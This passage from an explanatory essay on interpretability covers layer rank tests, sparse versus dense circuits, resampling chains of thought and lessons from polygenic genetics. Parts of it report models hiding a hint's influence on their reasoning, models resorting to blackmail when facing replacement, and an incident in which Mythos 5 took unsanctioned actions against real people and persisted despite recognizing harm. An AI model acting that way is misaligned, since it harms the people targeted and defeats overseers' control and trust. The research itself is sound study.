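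The experimenter first records the vector that a layer's intersection units jointly add to the residual stream at each token, then removes the units and adds back an approximation of these vectors built from only r fixed directions. The smallest r that restores the loss is the effective rank of the layer's contribution. If 100 units always share the same activation, their combined output is that activation times one fixed vector, so a rank of 1 is enough. If the 100 units vary independently and write in different directions, the rank must be close to 100.

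| | Layer 0 | Layers 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank needed to restore the loss | 4 | about 256 |
| How closely the best single unit tracks a signal (correlation) | above 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

In layer 0, about 180 units carried each signal. In the late layers, each signal combined 15 to 40 units, and no single unit could replace it. The strength of activity also poorly predicted its importance to performance. In every layer, one direction accounted for at least 74% of the variation in the units' activity, but restoring the strongest direction alone in layer 10 recovered only 3.7% of the lost performance.

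The rank test doesn't distinguish backups from equal shares, so it cannot establish that the early copies, which Oskin describes as redundant, are redundant in the sense used here. The rank is 1 whether a hundred units each supply 1% of a signal or any one of them would be enough.

The high rank of the late layers is also weaker evidence for diffuse decisions than it looks. Oskin measured the rank over many tokens, and a layer with 256 features would need a rank of 256 even if each feature alone determined a different kind of prediction. Repeating the test on a single choice, such as between "is" and "are", would show how many directions that choice depends on.

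Oskin examined one prediction in detail, the word "than" after "The cat is much bigger". The model with logical units had about 31 effective contributors to this prediction, compared with about 1,200 in an ordinary model of the same size. The number fell to about 15 in a version whose training also penalized units for being active at the same time. Other predictions, such as the word after "They will never", still drew on hundreds of components.

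All these models predicted ordinary text about equally well, though Oskin trained only one of each. If the result replicates, a model can use 15 contributors or 1,200 to predict the same word with little effect on its accuracy. Weak pressures such as weight decay could then determine how widely it spreads the computation.

### From sparse models back to ordinary ones

Good predictions are weak evidence of how a model arrives at them. A compact circuit in a sparse model shows that a compact solution exists, but an ordinary model may have learned a different solution.

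The best evidence that sparse and dense models share a method comes from the bracket-counting task, in which a model must close a list with one bracket or two. The sparse model tracks nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The dense models may therefore rely on a similar average, though this doesn't show how many components compute it.

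Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, connecting the two at every layer with *bridges*, which are learned maps that translate activity from one model to the other. They changed a single channel for quotation mark type in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. Like other successful steering, these edits don't show how many components normally set the activity they change.

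Comparing circuits directly has given no clear answer. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The dense version's circuits shared few groups of connections with those of a version that had 75% of its weights set to zero, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. The two versions' lists of top ten attention heads overlapped much more when Sheng and Fu used a fixed rule to break ties in the scores, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random. Even a low overlap does not necessarily mean that the computation differs.

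*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites the weight matrices of a trained dense model as units that each read from and write to only a few places, then looks for circuits among those units. This avoids the need to match two models. If the rewritten version closely reproduces the original, a compact circuit found in it is better evidence about the dense model than one from a network trained to be sparse. The circuit would still have to pass the tests that exposed problems in the pruned circuits, including the test with the rescaling factors held fixed.

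## Looking for the decision in a chain of reasoning

The studies discussed so far examine how a network chooses a single token or a short answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, called a chain of thought, can run to thousands of tokens. The network runs once for each token, usually chooses it partly at random, and then adds it to the input for the next run. A decision can therefore be spread over the text, over the network's components, or both. One sentence might settle an answer even if ten thousand neurons helped produce it, while another answer might develop over forty sentences, each produced by a small circuit.

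### Cutting the text and continuing it

Researchers use resampling to find which sentences affect the final answer. They cut the text after each sentence, have the model continue it many times, and count the final answers. The counts show how likely each answer was at that point in the reasoning. A sentence's effect on an answer is the percentage of continuations from just after the sentence that reach that answer, minus the percentage from just before it.

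Suppose a model has to choose between A and B. Researchers cut off its reasoning after sentence 11 and sample 100 continuations, and 20 of them end in A. When they cut it off after sentence 12 instead, 80 of 100 end in A, so sentence 12 raised the share by 60 percentage points. In another run the share also rises from 20% to 80%, but over forty sentences that add 1.5 points each.

The second run is much harder to study. With 100 continuations per cut, a percentage near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such percentages has a standard error of about 7. An effect of 1.5 points is too small to detect at that sample size. Making it twice the standard error would take almost 9,000 continuations at every cut. The total rise of 60 points is still obvious, so researchers can often tell that a shift was gradual but not which sentences contributed to it.

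The effects within a run always add up to the total change, because each is measured from where the last one ended. As with direct logit attribution, this is just arithmetic and doesn't show that the sentences act independently. Every finished run ends with one answer, so the percentage for that answer has to reach 100%. It may be there before the reasoning begins, get there in one jump, or climb gradually.

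### How often one step changes the answer

In an early study, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for sudden jumps in the likely outcome of responses from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They took about 30 questions from each of seven tasks and generated one response per question. At every token of that response, they tried up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. This took about a million tokens per question. They then used a statistical model to test whether the likely outcome had changed abruptly at any point.

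| Task | Questions with at least one turning point |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% |
| Questions that require several facts | 32% |
| Word problems, multiple choice | 30% |
| Word problems, open answer | 27% |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% |
| Keeping track of coin flips | 0% |

The average over the seven tasks is 29%. In most of the other cases, the model gave a high probability to one outcome throughout, so the reasoning did little to determine the result.

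In one example, the right answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until token 34. There the response named Mia Sara instead, and from then on nearly all the probability was on the wrong answer. Some turning points were less obvious, such as an opening parenthesis in a word problem.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often a model would finish a response without picking a token that substantially changed the likely outcome. The average ranged from 13% to 33% across tasks. For coin flips it was 20%, which implies that about 80% of responses would contain such a token. That is hard to reconcile with the absence of turning points on that task. The method may be partly responsible. It weights each continuation by its probability, even though probable continuations already appear more often in the sample, so a few continuations can dominate an estimate and make changes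 look more abrupt than they are.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences, using a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations with it in place and 100 without it.

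A replacement sentence often means much the same as the original, in which case an unchanged answer reveals little about the original's effect. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only continuations that began with a sentence of clearly different meaning. By this measure, sentences containing a plan or doubt about an earlier step had larger effects than sentences containing a recalled fact or a calculation. Calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences, but an earlier plan often determines which calculations the model will do.

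One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which would make 20, but the first 6 (0110) loses its leading zero, so the answer is 19. The model started towards 20, and its chance of ending up with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. The chance rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal first. A single run can therefore contain both a gradual shift and a sudden one. An older test, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has not yet done the conversion.

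This study shows what kinds of sentence tend to move an undecided answer. It can't show how common turning points are, because Bogdan and colleagues left out problems that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

### Influence that builds up gradually

The best evidence for gradual shifts comes from experiments with hints. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one response that gave the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

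They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the response, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this, keeping one more sentence each time. The model gave the suggested answer more often as they kept more of the hinted reasoning, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check. Across all the responses, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

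An average over the 40 questions could not have established that the influence was gradual. If forty runs each jumped from 20% to 80% at a single sentence, the first run at sentence 1, the second at sentence 2, and so on, their average would rise by 1.5 points per sentence, just like a run in which every sentence contributes equally. The claim is credible because Macar and colleagues also plotted ten of the runs separately.

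These three studies don't give an overall rate of turning points. Bigelow and colleagues found them in 0 to 63% of questions, depending on the task, but they tested an old model that wrote short responses. Bogdan and colleagues excluded answers that were settled in advance, while Macar and colleagues selected responses that ended in the hinted answer.

When effects are too small to measure in one run, researchers can pool them across many. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate, changing only the name on the résumé. They generated 500 responses for each version, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. For example, remarks that the candidate was overqualified pushed the decision towards "no". On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between stereotypically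 Black female and White male names, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

If researchers remove a sentence from a chain of reasoning, the model may make the same point a few sentences later, much as a backup head can take over after an ablation. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the point stopped coming back, and called the number of attempts its resilience. They applied this to a test scenario in which four models, facing replacement, sometimes resorted to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation stopped coming back after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. The reason a model writes down may therefore have little to do with what it does, though Macar and colleagues point out that a motive could still influence the model without depending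 on those sentences.

They also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had little effect on average. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point in the text worked much better, and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. An edit may therefore fail because it doesn't fit the surrounding text.

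### Replaying a real incident

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), is about a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the exercise. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took at least one unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs.

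Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious run with changed details. On a long task, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation with no internet access. They prepared 16 edits. In some, they wrote that the person affected was real and unconnected with the exercise, or that the model was on the live internet. In others, they removed details that the model had cited as signs of a simulation. They ran 25 continuations with no edits, 25 with two edits, and so on up to 16.

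With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not, when asked directly, that going ahead would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still persisted in all 25 continuations that included all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to act against these people, it persisted in only 3 of 25.

The facts may have mattered even though the outcome changed only when the prohibition was added. The researchers tested the prohibition only on top of the 16 edits, so it may have worked partly because of them. The edits may also have weakened the model's tendency to persist without changing the outcome, just as one switched vote doesn't change an 11 to 0 result. In addition, the model had not produced the edits itself at that point in the text, and Macar and colleagues found that such insertions tend to have little effect. The model's direct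 answers show that it could use the new information, which makes it less likely that it overlooked the edits.

The model also made a large difference. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted a similar unsanctioned action in 60% of runs, while seven other models did so in 0 to 32%. Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the later models are better aligned or better at recognizing a test.

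Mythos 5 did gradually come to say more often that the person was simulated. The researchers found this by questioning it after every turn of the 25 continuations with all 16 edits. Another AI model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime and judged that it suggested the person was real in 18 continuations and simulated in only one. Mythos 5 persisted in all 25, including while it still said that the person was real, so this change cannot be the main explanation of its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model used "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that would let it finish the task.

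Why the model reasons this way remains unexplained. The researchers suspect that training rewarded it for finishing tasks even when it relied on false conclusions, but they had little information about the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

The replays also don't show how the plan arose, because the summary already contained it. They tested only what would stop the model from carrying it out. In the original test, 34 of 43 runs involved no unsanctioned action, whereas the replayed model nearly always persisted unless explicitly told not to. Whatever set the serious run apart probably happened before the point where the replays began. Resampling from earlier points could show whether it was one step or many.

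### From the text back to the components

A transformer can recompute all its stored activations from the tokens, so the text is all it carries forward from one token to the next. If the percentage jumps after sentence 13, something in sentence 13 made the difference. But resampling doesn't show which components produced that sentence, which ones responded to it later, or how many there were. To find out, researchers would have to use ablation or attribution at those tokens.

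Bogdan and colleagues found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, typically ones that plan, express doubt or check a result. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. Sentences that received more attention from these heads tended to have larger effects on later sentences, but the average correlation was only 0.22, so the heads account for at most a small part of those effects.

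Some turning points may have no cause among the components. In a physics question that Bigelow and colleagues studied, the answer depended on the first digit of a number. The model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" 29%. In ordinary use, a random draw would decide between them. Studying the components could explain why "9" was more likely, but not why one run produced "9" and another produced "8".

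## What genetics learned from traits with thousands of causes

Geneticists have spent more than a century studying traits, such as height or the risk of schizophrenia, that are shaped by a great many genetic variants (places in the DNA where people differ), each with a small effect. With data from millions of people, they can now predict some of these traits fairly well without knowing how most of the variants act. They have also worked out why a simple sum of effects can fit the data even when the underlying biology is full of interactions, which matters for anyone who fits a linear model to ablation results.

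### Fisher's sum

After biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas in 1900, they split into two camps. The Mendelians studied traits that come in distinct kinds and thought that evolution worked mainly through large mutations. The biometricians measured traits that vary continuously, such as height, and doubted that discrete genes could produce them. Barton (2022), in *The “New Synthesis”*, notes that Mendel had already suggested that many discrete factors together could produce variation that looks continuous. In 1918 the statistician R. A. Fisher showed mathematically that Mendel's rules, applied to many genes at once, predict the correlations that the biometricians had measured between relatives.

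Suppose 100 places in the genome affect height. Everyone has two copies of each place, one from each parent, and each copy has an even chance of being a taller version that adds 1 cm. The number of taller versions a person has then behaves like the number of heads in 200 coin tosses. Heights form a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 7 cm, close to the real figure for adult men. With 10,000 places, each taller version would need to add only 0.1 cm to give the same spread.

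The infinitesimal model takes this to its limit, with ever more genes of ever smaller effect. It predicts how a trait will vary among the offspring of two parents without identifying any genes, and animal breeders have relied on it for decades. Fisher justified the model by adding up separate effects, but Barton points out that it also holds when genes interact, provided that the variation in the population is small compared with what selection could eventually produce from it. So the model's success does not show that genes act independently.

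### Twelve thousand variants for height

Nobody knew how many genes a typical trait involved until researchers could test the whole genome. In 1999, an analysis of autism concluded that the number of places in the genome involved must be large, perhaps 15 or more. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) remark in *An expanded view of complex traits* that this estimate was strikingly high at the time but now seems quaintly low. Researchers now use genome-wide association studies, which measure a large number of common variants in many people and test each one for a correlation with the trait. Most of these variants are single-letter differences in the DNA, called SNPs.

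Height has been the main test case because it is easy to measure and genetic differences account for much of its variation. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* puts this share, called heritability, at about 80% and describes the disappointment when the variants found in the first studies explained only about 5% of the variation. The 2014 figures below come from Boyle and colleagues, and the 24% figure for the later study of 700,000 people comes from *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine*.

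| Height study | People | Places or variants found | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three studies together | over 50,000 | 54 | about 5% |
| 2014 | about 250,000 | 697 | 16% |
| Later meta-analysis | about 700,000 | about 3,290 | 24% |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 | 40% |

The last row is from *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022). The 12,111 variants it reports account for nearly all the variation in height that common SNPs can explain in people of European ancestry, so larger studies of the same kind should add little for this group. Rare variants, which these studies mostly miss, probably account for much of the remaining heritability.

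Height is therefore a very clear example of a diffuse outcome. Each of the 12,111 variants has little effect, but together they explain a lot of the variation in height. The variants are concentrated in 7,209 segments that cover about 21% of the genome, and they are densest near genes with a known role in growth.

### Predicting without explaining

To predict a trait, researchers add up a person's variants in a polygenic score:

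score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of variant i that the person has, and βᵢ is the estimated effect of one copy. COAR fits the same kind of formula to ablated networks, with components in place of variants.

A variant can have a large β without affecting the trait. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so variants that lie close together tend to occur in the same people. If one of them affects height, its neighbours will correlate with height too. Broekema, Bakker and Jonkers (2020), in *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization*, report that strongly correlated variants can lie as far as 500,000 letters apart, and that over 95% of them are outside genes. Finding the variant that affects the trait doesn't necessarily identify the gene it acts on. In one set of experiments on autoimmune disease, only 14% of the physical contacts between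 a variant and a gene involved the nearest gene. A well-known group of obesity variants lies inside the gene *FTO* but appears to act on *IRX3*, another gene some distance away. A polygenic score can use these variants equally well whichever gene they affect.

Scores predict less accurately when researchers apply them to a different population. The variants that Yengo and colleagues identified explain 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only about 10 to 20% in other groups. The variants seem to have similar effects across groups. The groups differ mostly in how common the variants are and which nearby variants are inherited with them, so a marker that stands in for the real cause in one population may be a poor substitute in another.

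Dairy farmers choose bulls using scores built from genetic markers. According to Barton, this doubled the rate at which milk yields were improving, even though nobody had identified the genes responsible. Barton is more doubtful about using such scores in medicine, because a slightly better estimate of someone's risk of several diseases will rarely help that patient.

Removing components at random avoids the problem of correlated neighbours. Each removal is independent of the others, so a component can't get credit merely because it tends to be active at the same time as another one. A classifier trained on a network's ordinary activity can still credit a component for that reason. For example, the attention heads whose activity best separated true answers from false ones turned out not to be especially good places to edit.

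### Core genes and peripheral genes

Boyle and colleagues tried to explain why so many variants matter. They estimated that more than 100,000 SNPs affect height independently, and that 62% of all common SNPs are associated with an effect on height, often because they tend to be inherited with a nearby SNP that has one. The median SNP was associated with a height difference of 0.14 mm, about a tenth of the median for SNPs that passed the usual significance test.

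They then looked at where the variants for schizophrenia, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis lie. Genes with an obvious role, such as immune genes in Crohn's disease, contributed only slightly more than their share of the inherited risk, though one would expect them to account for most of it. In general, larger categories of genes contributed more, and the largest category, genes whose proteins bind to other proteins, contributed the most for all three diseases. Only DNA that was inactive in the relevant tissues contributed little or nothing.

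Their explanation, the omnigenic model, divides genes into two groups. A modest number of *core genes* affect the trait directly. All other genes active in the relevant cells are *peripheral* and affect the trait by altering the activity of core genes. Cells regulate their genes through densely connected networks, so most peripheral genes are probably only a few steps from a core gene.

Peripheral genes can account for most of the variation in a trait because there are so many of them. Suppose a trait has 100 core genes, each with an effect of 1, and 10,000 peripheral genes, each with an effect of 0.2, and that variants in all of them are equally common. A gene's contribution to the variation is proportional to the square of its effect, so the core genes contribute 100 × 1² = 100 units and the peripheral genes contribute 10,000 × 0.2² = 400. The peripheral genes therefore account for 80%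 of the variation, even though they have no direct role in the trait.

Rare variants give some support to the distinction. In studies of schizophrenia, rare variants with large effects occurred disproportionately in genes for synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The common variants were not significantly concentrated in these genes, though some lay near them.

The omnigenic model resembles a network in which hundreds of early components each slightly adjust a variable that a few later components use. Boyle and colleagues suggest a possible formal definition of core genes, under which the peripheral genes provide no further information about the trait once the states of all the core genes are known. A test like this is too easy to satisfy in a transformer, because the last components to write to the residual stream could qualify as a "core" in any transformer. As with patching, the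 proposed core has to lie well before the output.

### Objections and later tests

In 2018 Naomi Wray and colleagues argued that the assumption that core genes exist was unwarranted. Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait* reports Wray's view that the idea of a small set of core genes is misleading for most common diseases, which may result from disturbances at innumerable places in the genome, together with the environment. Wray accepts the distinction between core genes and others for some conditions. A defect in one gene causes Huntington's disease, for example, while other genes seem to influence when symptoms begin. Boyle and colleagues had themselves raised the possibility that some diseases have no core genes.

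A geneticist interviewed in *Challenges in understanding common disease* (2017) saw little reason for excitement about the model, since specialists had known for years that common diseases involve many genes. The same interview gives the example of statins, which lower cholesterol and reduce the risk of heart disease, although thousands of variants influence both. An outcome with diffuse causes can therefore still have one very good place to intervene.

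Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. They propose that most of the heritability comes from variants that weakly affect the activity of distant genes. Critics had suggested a simpler explanation, that a disease such as diabetes involves many variants because it combines several processes, each with its own genes. But *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (2021), also from the group behind the omnigenic model, found that even the level of urate in the blood, a much simpler trait, can involve a huge number of variants.

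In 2024 Natália Ružičková, Michal Hledík and Gašper Tkačik published a quantitative omnigenic model and tested it on the activity of yeast genes. In this model, the effect of a variant can spread only along the connections of a known regulatory network. It predicted gene activity about as well as standard association methods, with hundreds of times fewer parameters. This supports the mechanism more strongly than a good fit from an unrestricted sum would, because a model built on the wrong network should have predicted badly.

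In 2025, Pritchard's group took a more experimental approach in a study of blood-cell traits led by Mineto Ota. Rare variants that disable a gene indicate whether losing that gene raises or lowers the trait. Experiments that switch off genes one at a time in cultured cells show which other genes respond. The researchers combined the two to trace the effects of some genes through groups of genes that the cell regulates together. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they combine attribution scores with interventions.

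Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks*, cite a study of poplar trees in which predictions needed both core and peripheral genes. They say the omnigenic model's main weakness is that researchers have no agreed way to identify peripheral genes or measure their contribution. They attribute the small contribution of core genes to natural selection, which tends to remove variants with large effects. The variants that remain common do little harm, so a long list of small effects partly reflects which variants selection has not removed.

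Yengo and colleagues' map also counts against the strongest version of the model, in which nearly every active gene matters. If a fifth of the genome contains nearly all of the contribution from common variants, any effects elsewhere must add up to very little. The data fit a model with thousands of contributors better than one in which every active gene contributes noticeably.

A trait with thousands of genetic causes may still have a compact mechanism. Barton distinguishes polygenic *variation* from diffuse *function*. Selection could have perfected a single tight connection through many slight changes, and thousands of variants could each disturb a simple pathway. Barton thinks polygenic variation makes diffuse function more plausible but does not require it, and warns that biologists' preference for the simplest systems makes it hard to judge what is typical. Published circuits in language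 models are also biased toward simple cases.

### The evidence for additive effects

The polygenic score assumes that the effects of variants add up, and it works surprisingly well. One test of this assumption compares identical and fraternal twins. Identical twins share all their variants and fraternal twins share half on average, so if effects add up, identical twins should be twice as similar as fraternal twins. Interactions between pairs of variants would make the ratio larger, because fraternal twins share any given pair only about a quarter of the time.

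In *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (2008), Hill, Goddard and Visscher averaged the correlations between Australian twins across 86 traits. The average was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, a ratio of exactly two to one. A shared upbringing would lower the ratio and could hide the effect of interactions, but Hill and colleagues think the two are unlikely to cancel exactly.

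More recently, Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a flexible model could find interactions that a sum of separate effects leaves out. They trained neural networks to predict 28 traits from the DNA of participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They found signs of small nonlinear effects, but ordinary linear regression predicted the traits better. Some of the apparent interactions were also misleading, since two markers can seem to interact when together they only indicate the presence of a third variant.

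Results from yeast are more mixed. *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation* (2015) studied the offspring of two strains and attributed 43% of the variation in a typical trait to additive effects and 9% to interactions between pairs of genes. Cromie, Lo and colleagues (2026) crossed eight strains and measured how fast 9,344 of their descendants grew in ten conditions (*Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*). Genetic differences accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation in growth, but additive effects for only 38 to 76%. For growth on the sugar galactose, a few genes divided the yeast into groups whose growth depended on different sets of other genes.

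### Why interactions can look additive

Biologists know from laboratory work that genes often interact. *Open problems in human trait genetics* (2022) distinguishes *biological* interaction, in which variants affect one another's action in the cell, from *statistical* interaction, in which a sum of the variants' separate effects fits the population data poorly. Biological interaction can be common even when statistical interaction is rare.

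Hill and colleagues attribute this to how common the variants are. In an extreme interaction, a variant raises a trait in people with one version of a second gene and lowers it in people with the other. If the two versions of each gene are equally common, these effects cancel on average, and the additive share of the variance is zero. If one version of each gene has a frequency of only 10%, the additive share is 88%, because nearly everyone has the same version of the second gene and the first gene therefore has the same effect in nearly everyone.

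Theory predicts that most variants in a large population are either rare or nearly universal. Under that assumption, Hill and colleagues found that many kinds of interaction produce mostly additive variance. The additive share is low at some frequencies, but the genes usually cause little variation of any kind there, so they hardly affect the total.

In *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, Huang and Mackay (2016) accept the mathematics but argue that a large additive share of the variance does not show that genes act additively. The standard method fits the additive effects first, giving them as much of the variance as possible, and labels the rest "dominance" or "interaction", so the additive share is large partly because of the order of fitting.

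To demonstrate this, Huang and Mackay changed the order in which they fitted the terms. In one version, they first fitted a term in which one copy of a variant has the same effect as two. In another, they first paired variants at random and fitted a term for each pair's interaction. Both choices are arbitrary, yet each alternative accounted for a larger estimated share of the variation in height among 5,497 people than the additive term did. A large additive share therefore doesn't prove that genes act separately, because the same reasoning applied to these alternatives would lead to the opposite conclusion. Huang and Mackay do not recommend their alternatives for practical use, and they agree that the additive share is the right quantity for predicting how a population will respond to breeding.

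Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013) argue in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability* that most of the variation that persists under natural selection is non-additive, and that much of the additive variance researchers estimate is probably an artefact of it. This is a minority position, and the twin results are hard to reconcile with large interaction effects across whole populations. But neither side can determine how genes act inside a cell by measuring how well an additive model fits.

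### Lewontin on variance and causes

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a more general objection in 1974. *Diversity and its causes* traces the objection to a dispute with the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had attributed differences in IQ between Black and white Americans largely to genes. Lewontin replied that any division of variance into genetic and environmental parts depends on which genes and environments occur in the population studied, so it can't serve as a general account of what causes the trait.

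Lewontin gives the example of two people building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each person's contribution by counting the bricks they laid. But there is no sensible way to divide the wall between them if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks.

The difficulty appears in any outcome that requires two factors. Suppose that 99% of a population has factor A and 50% has factor B. Then B accounts for about 98% of the variance in the outcome and A for about 1%, because hardly anyone lacks A. Swapping the two frequencies would swap these shares, even though the mechanism would be the same.

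The choice of baseline has the same effect in a network, since patching between two prompts attributes nothing to a component that is equally necessary for both.

### Both needed, or either enough

The share of variance that a sum can explain is easy to calculate for two factors. Suppose each factor is present with probability p, independently of the other, and the outcome is coded as 1 if it occurs and 0 otherwise.

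If the outcome needs both factors, it occurs with probability p², so its variance is p²(1 − p²). The best additive prediction gives each factor a weight equal to the average difference it makes. A factor changes the outcome by 1 when its partner is present and by nothing when its partner is absent, so this weight is p. The presence of a single factor has a variance of p(1 − p), and the two weighted factors together explain

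2 × p² × p(1 − p) = 2p³(1 − p)

Dividing by the total variance gives

additive share = 2p³(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p²)] = 2p / (1 + p)

If either factor is enough, the outcome fails only when both are absent. The calculation is the same with p and 1 − p exchanged:

additive share = 2(1 − p) / (2 − p)

| Probability that each factor is present | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 97% |
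| 0.50 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 97% | 10% |

Hill and colleagues' results agree with this reasoning. In one of their models, a single working copy at either of two genes is enough. People have two copies of each gene, so any one of four copies is enough. When half of all copies work, extending the formula to four factors gives an additive share of 4/15, or 27%, the figure they report.

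In the 2015 yeast cross, each variant occurred in about half of the offspring, so rarity cannot explain why additive effects dominated. They made up 43 of the 52 percentage points of variance that the study divided between additive effects and pairwise interactions, or about 83%. We would see this share if every gene acted separately apart from some modest interactions, but also if half of the variance came from genes that act separately and half from pairs in which both genes are needed or either is enough. In the second case, additive effects would account for 100% of the variance from the separate genes and about 67% of the variance from the pairs, which averages to about 83%.

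### What this means for ablation

The next calculation is new. It applies the genetics formulas to an experiment like COAR with an ablation rate of 5%, so each component is present with probability 0.95.

Take components P and Q once more, where removing both lowers the margin by 2.0. A linear fit would give these results:

| Relationship between P and Q | Weight of each | Variance the pair causes | Additive share |
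|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one another | 0.1 | 0.010 | 10% |
| Equal and independent | 1.0 | 0.095 | 100% |
| Each useless without the other | 1.9 | 0.352 | 97% |

The pair whose members need each other looks almost perfectly additive. Removing either one lowers the margin by 2.0, and adding their separate effects gives the wrong answer mainly when both are missing, which happens in only one run in 400. The backups affect the margin only when both are missing, which is equally rare, so each gets a weight of 0.1 even though removing both lowers the margin by 2.0.

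If a network contained equal numbers of these three kinds of pair and no other interactions, only a third of its pairs would be additive. Yet if an experimenter removed 5% of the components, a linear model would explain 96% of the variance, a correlation of 0.98 with the measured margins. If the experimenter removed half of the components, the linear model would explain 75%. A very good linear fit at a low ablation rate is therefore poor evidence that a decision is diffuse in the strict sense.

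A bad fit tells us more. For the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, COAR's predictions explained only about 42% of the variance at a 5% ablation rate. Pairs that need each other cannot be responsible, since a sum explains 97% of their effect, and simple backup pairs cause too little variance to matter. Larger groups could be. If an outcome needs k components, the additive share is

k pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)

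At p = 0.95 this falls to 79% for ten components and 43% for thirty. So unless estimation error explains most of the gap, many filters in that network probably depend on one another in large groups, or the margin responds nonlinearly to the total amount of damage. Such nonlinearity could come from how Shah and colleagues define the margin, because the highest-scoring wrong class can change as filters are removed.

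The table also suggests a way to look for backups and dependencies without testing every pair of components. At an ablation rate of 10%, the weights would be 0.2 for copies, 1.0 for independent components and 1.8 for components that need each other. At 50% they would all be 1.0, the same as the Shapley values. A component whose weight rises with the ablation rate therefore probably has backups, and one whose weight falls probably depends on partners. However, removing half of a network would usually destroy it, and even moderate rates can push activity outside its normal range. Comparing rates of, say, 2% and 10% would be safer, but the differences would be smaller and take more runs to detect.

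Ablation is in one respect a worse guide to mechanism than natural variation. In a population, the working version of a gene is sometimes common and sometimes rare, so each kind of interaction shows up somewhere. In an ablation experiment, the working version of a component is always the common one, and this is the condition under which components that back each other up are hardest to detect.

### Where the comparison breaks down

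Association studies explain differences between people, so they cannot detect the effect of a gene that everyone has in the same form, even if nobody could live without it. Researchers also cannot rerun one person's childhood with a single variant changed, so they have to explain why that person is 180 cm tall mostly from averages over other people. With a neural network, an experimenter can hold the prompt fixed, alter one component, restore it and alter another, as many times as they like. They can therefore test directly why the model wrote "are" at a particular point.

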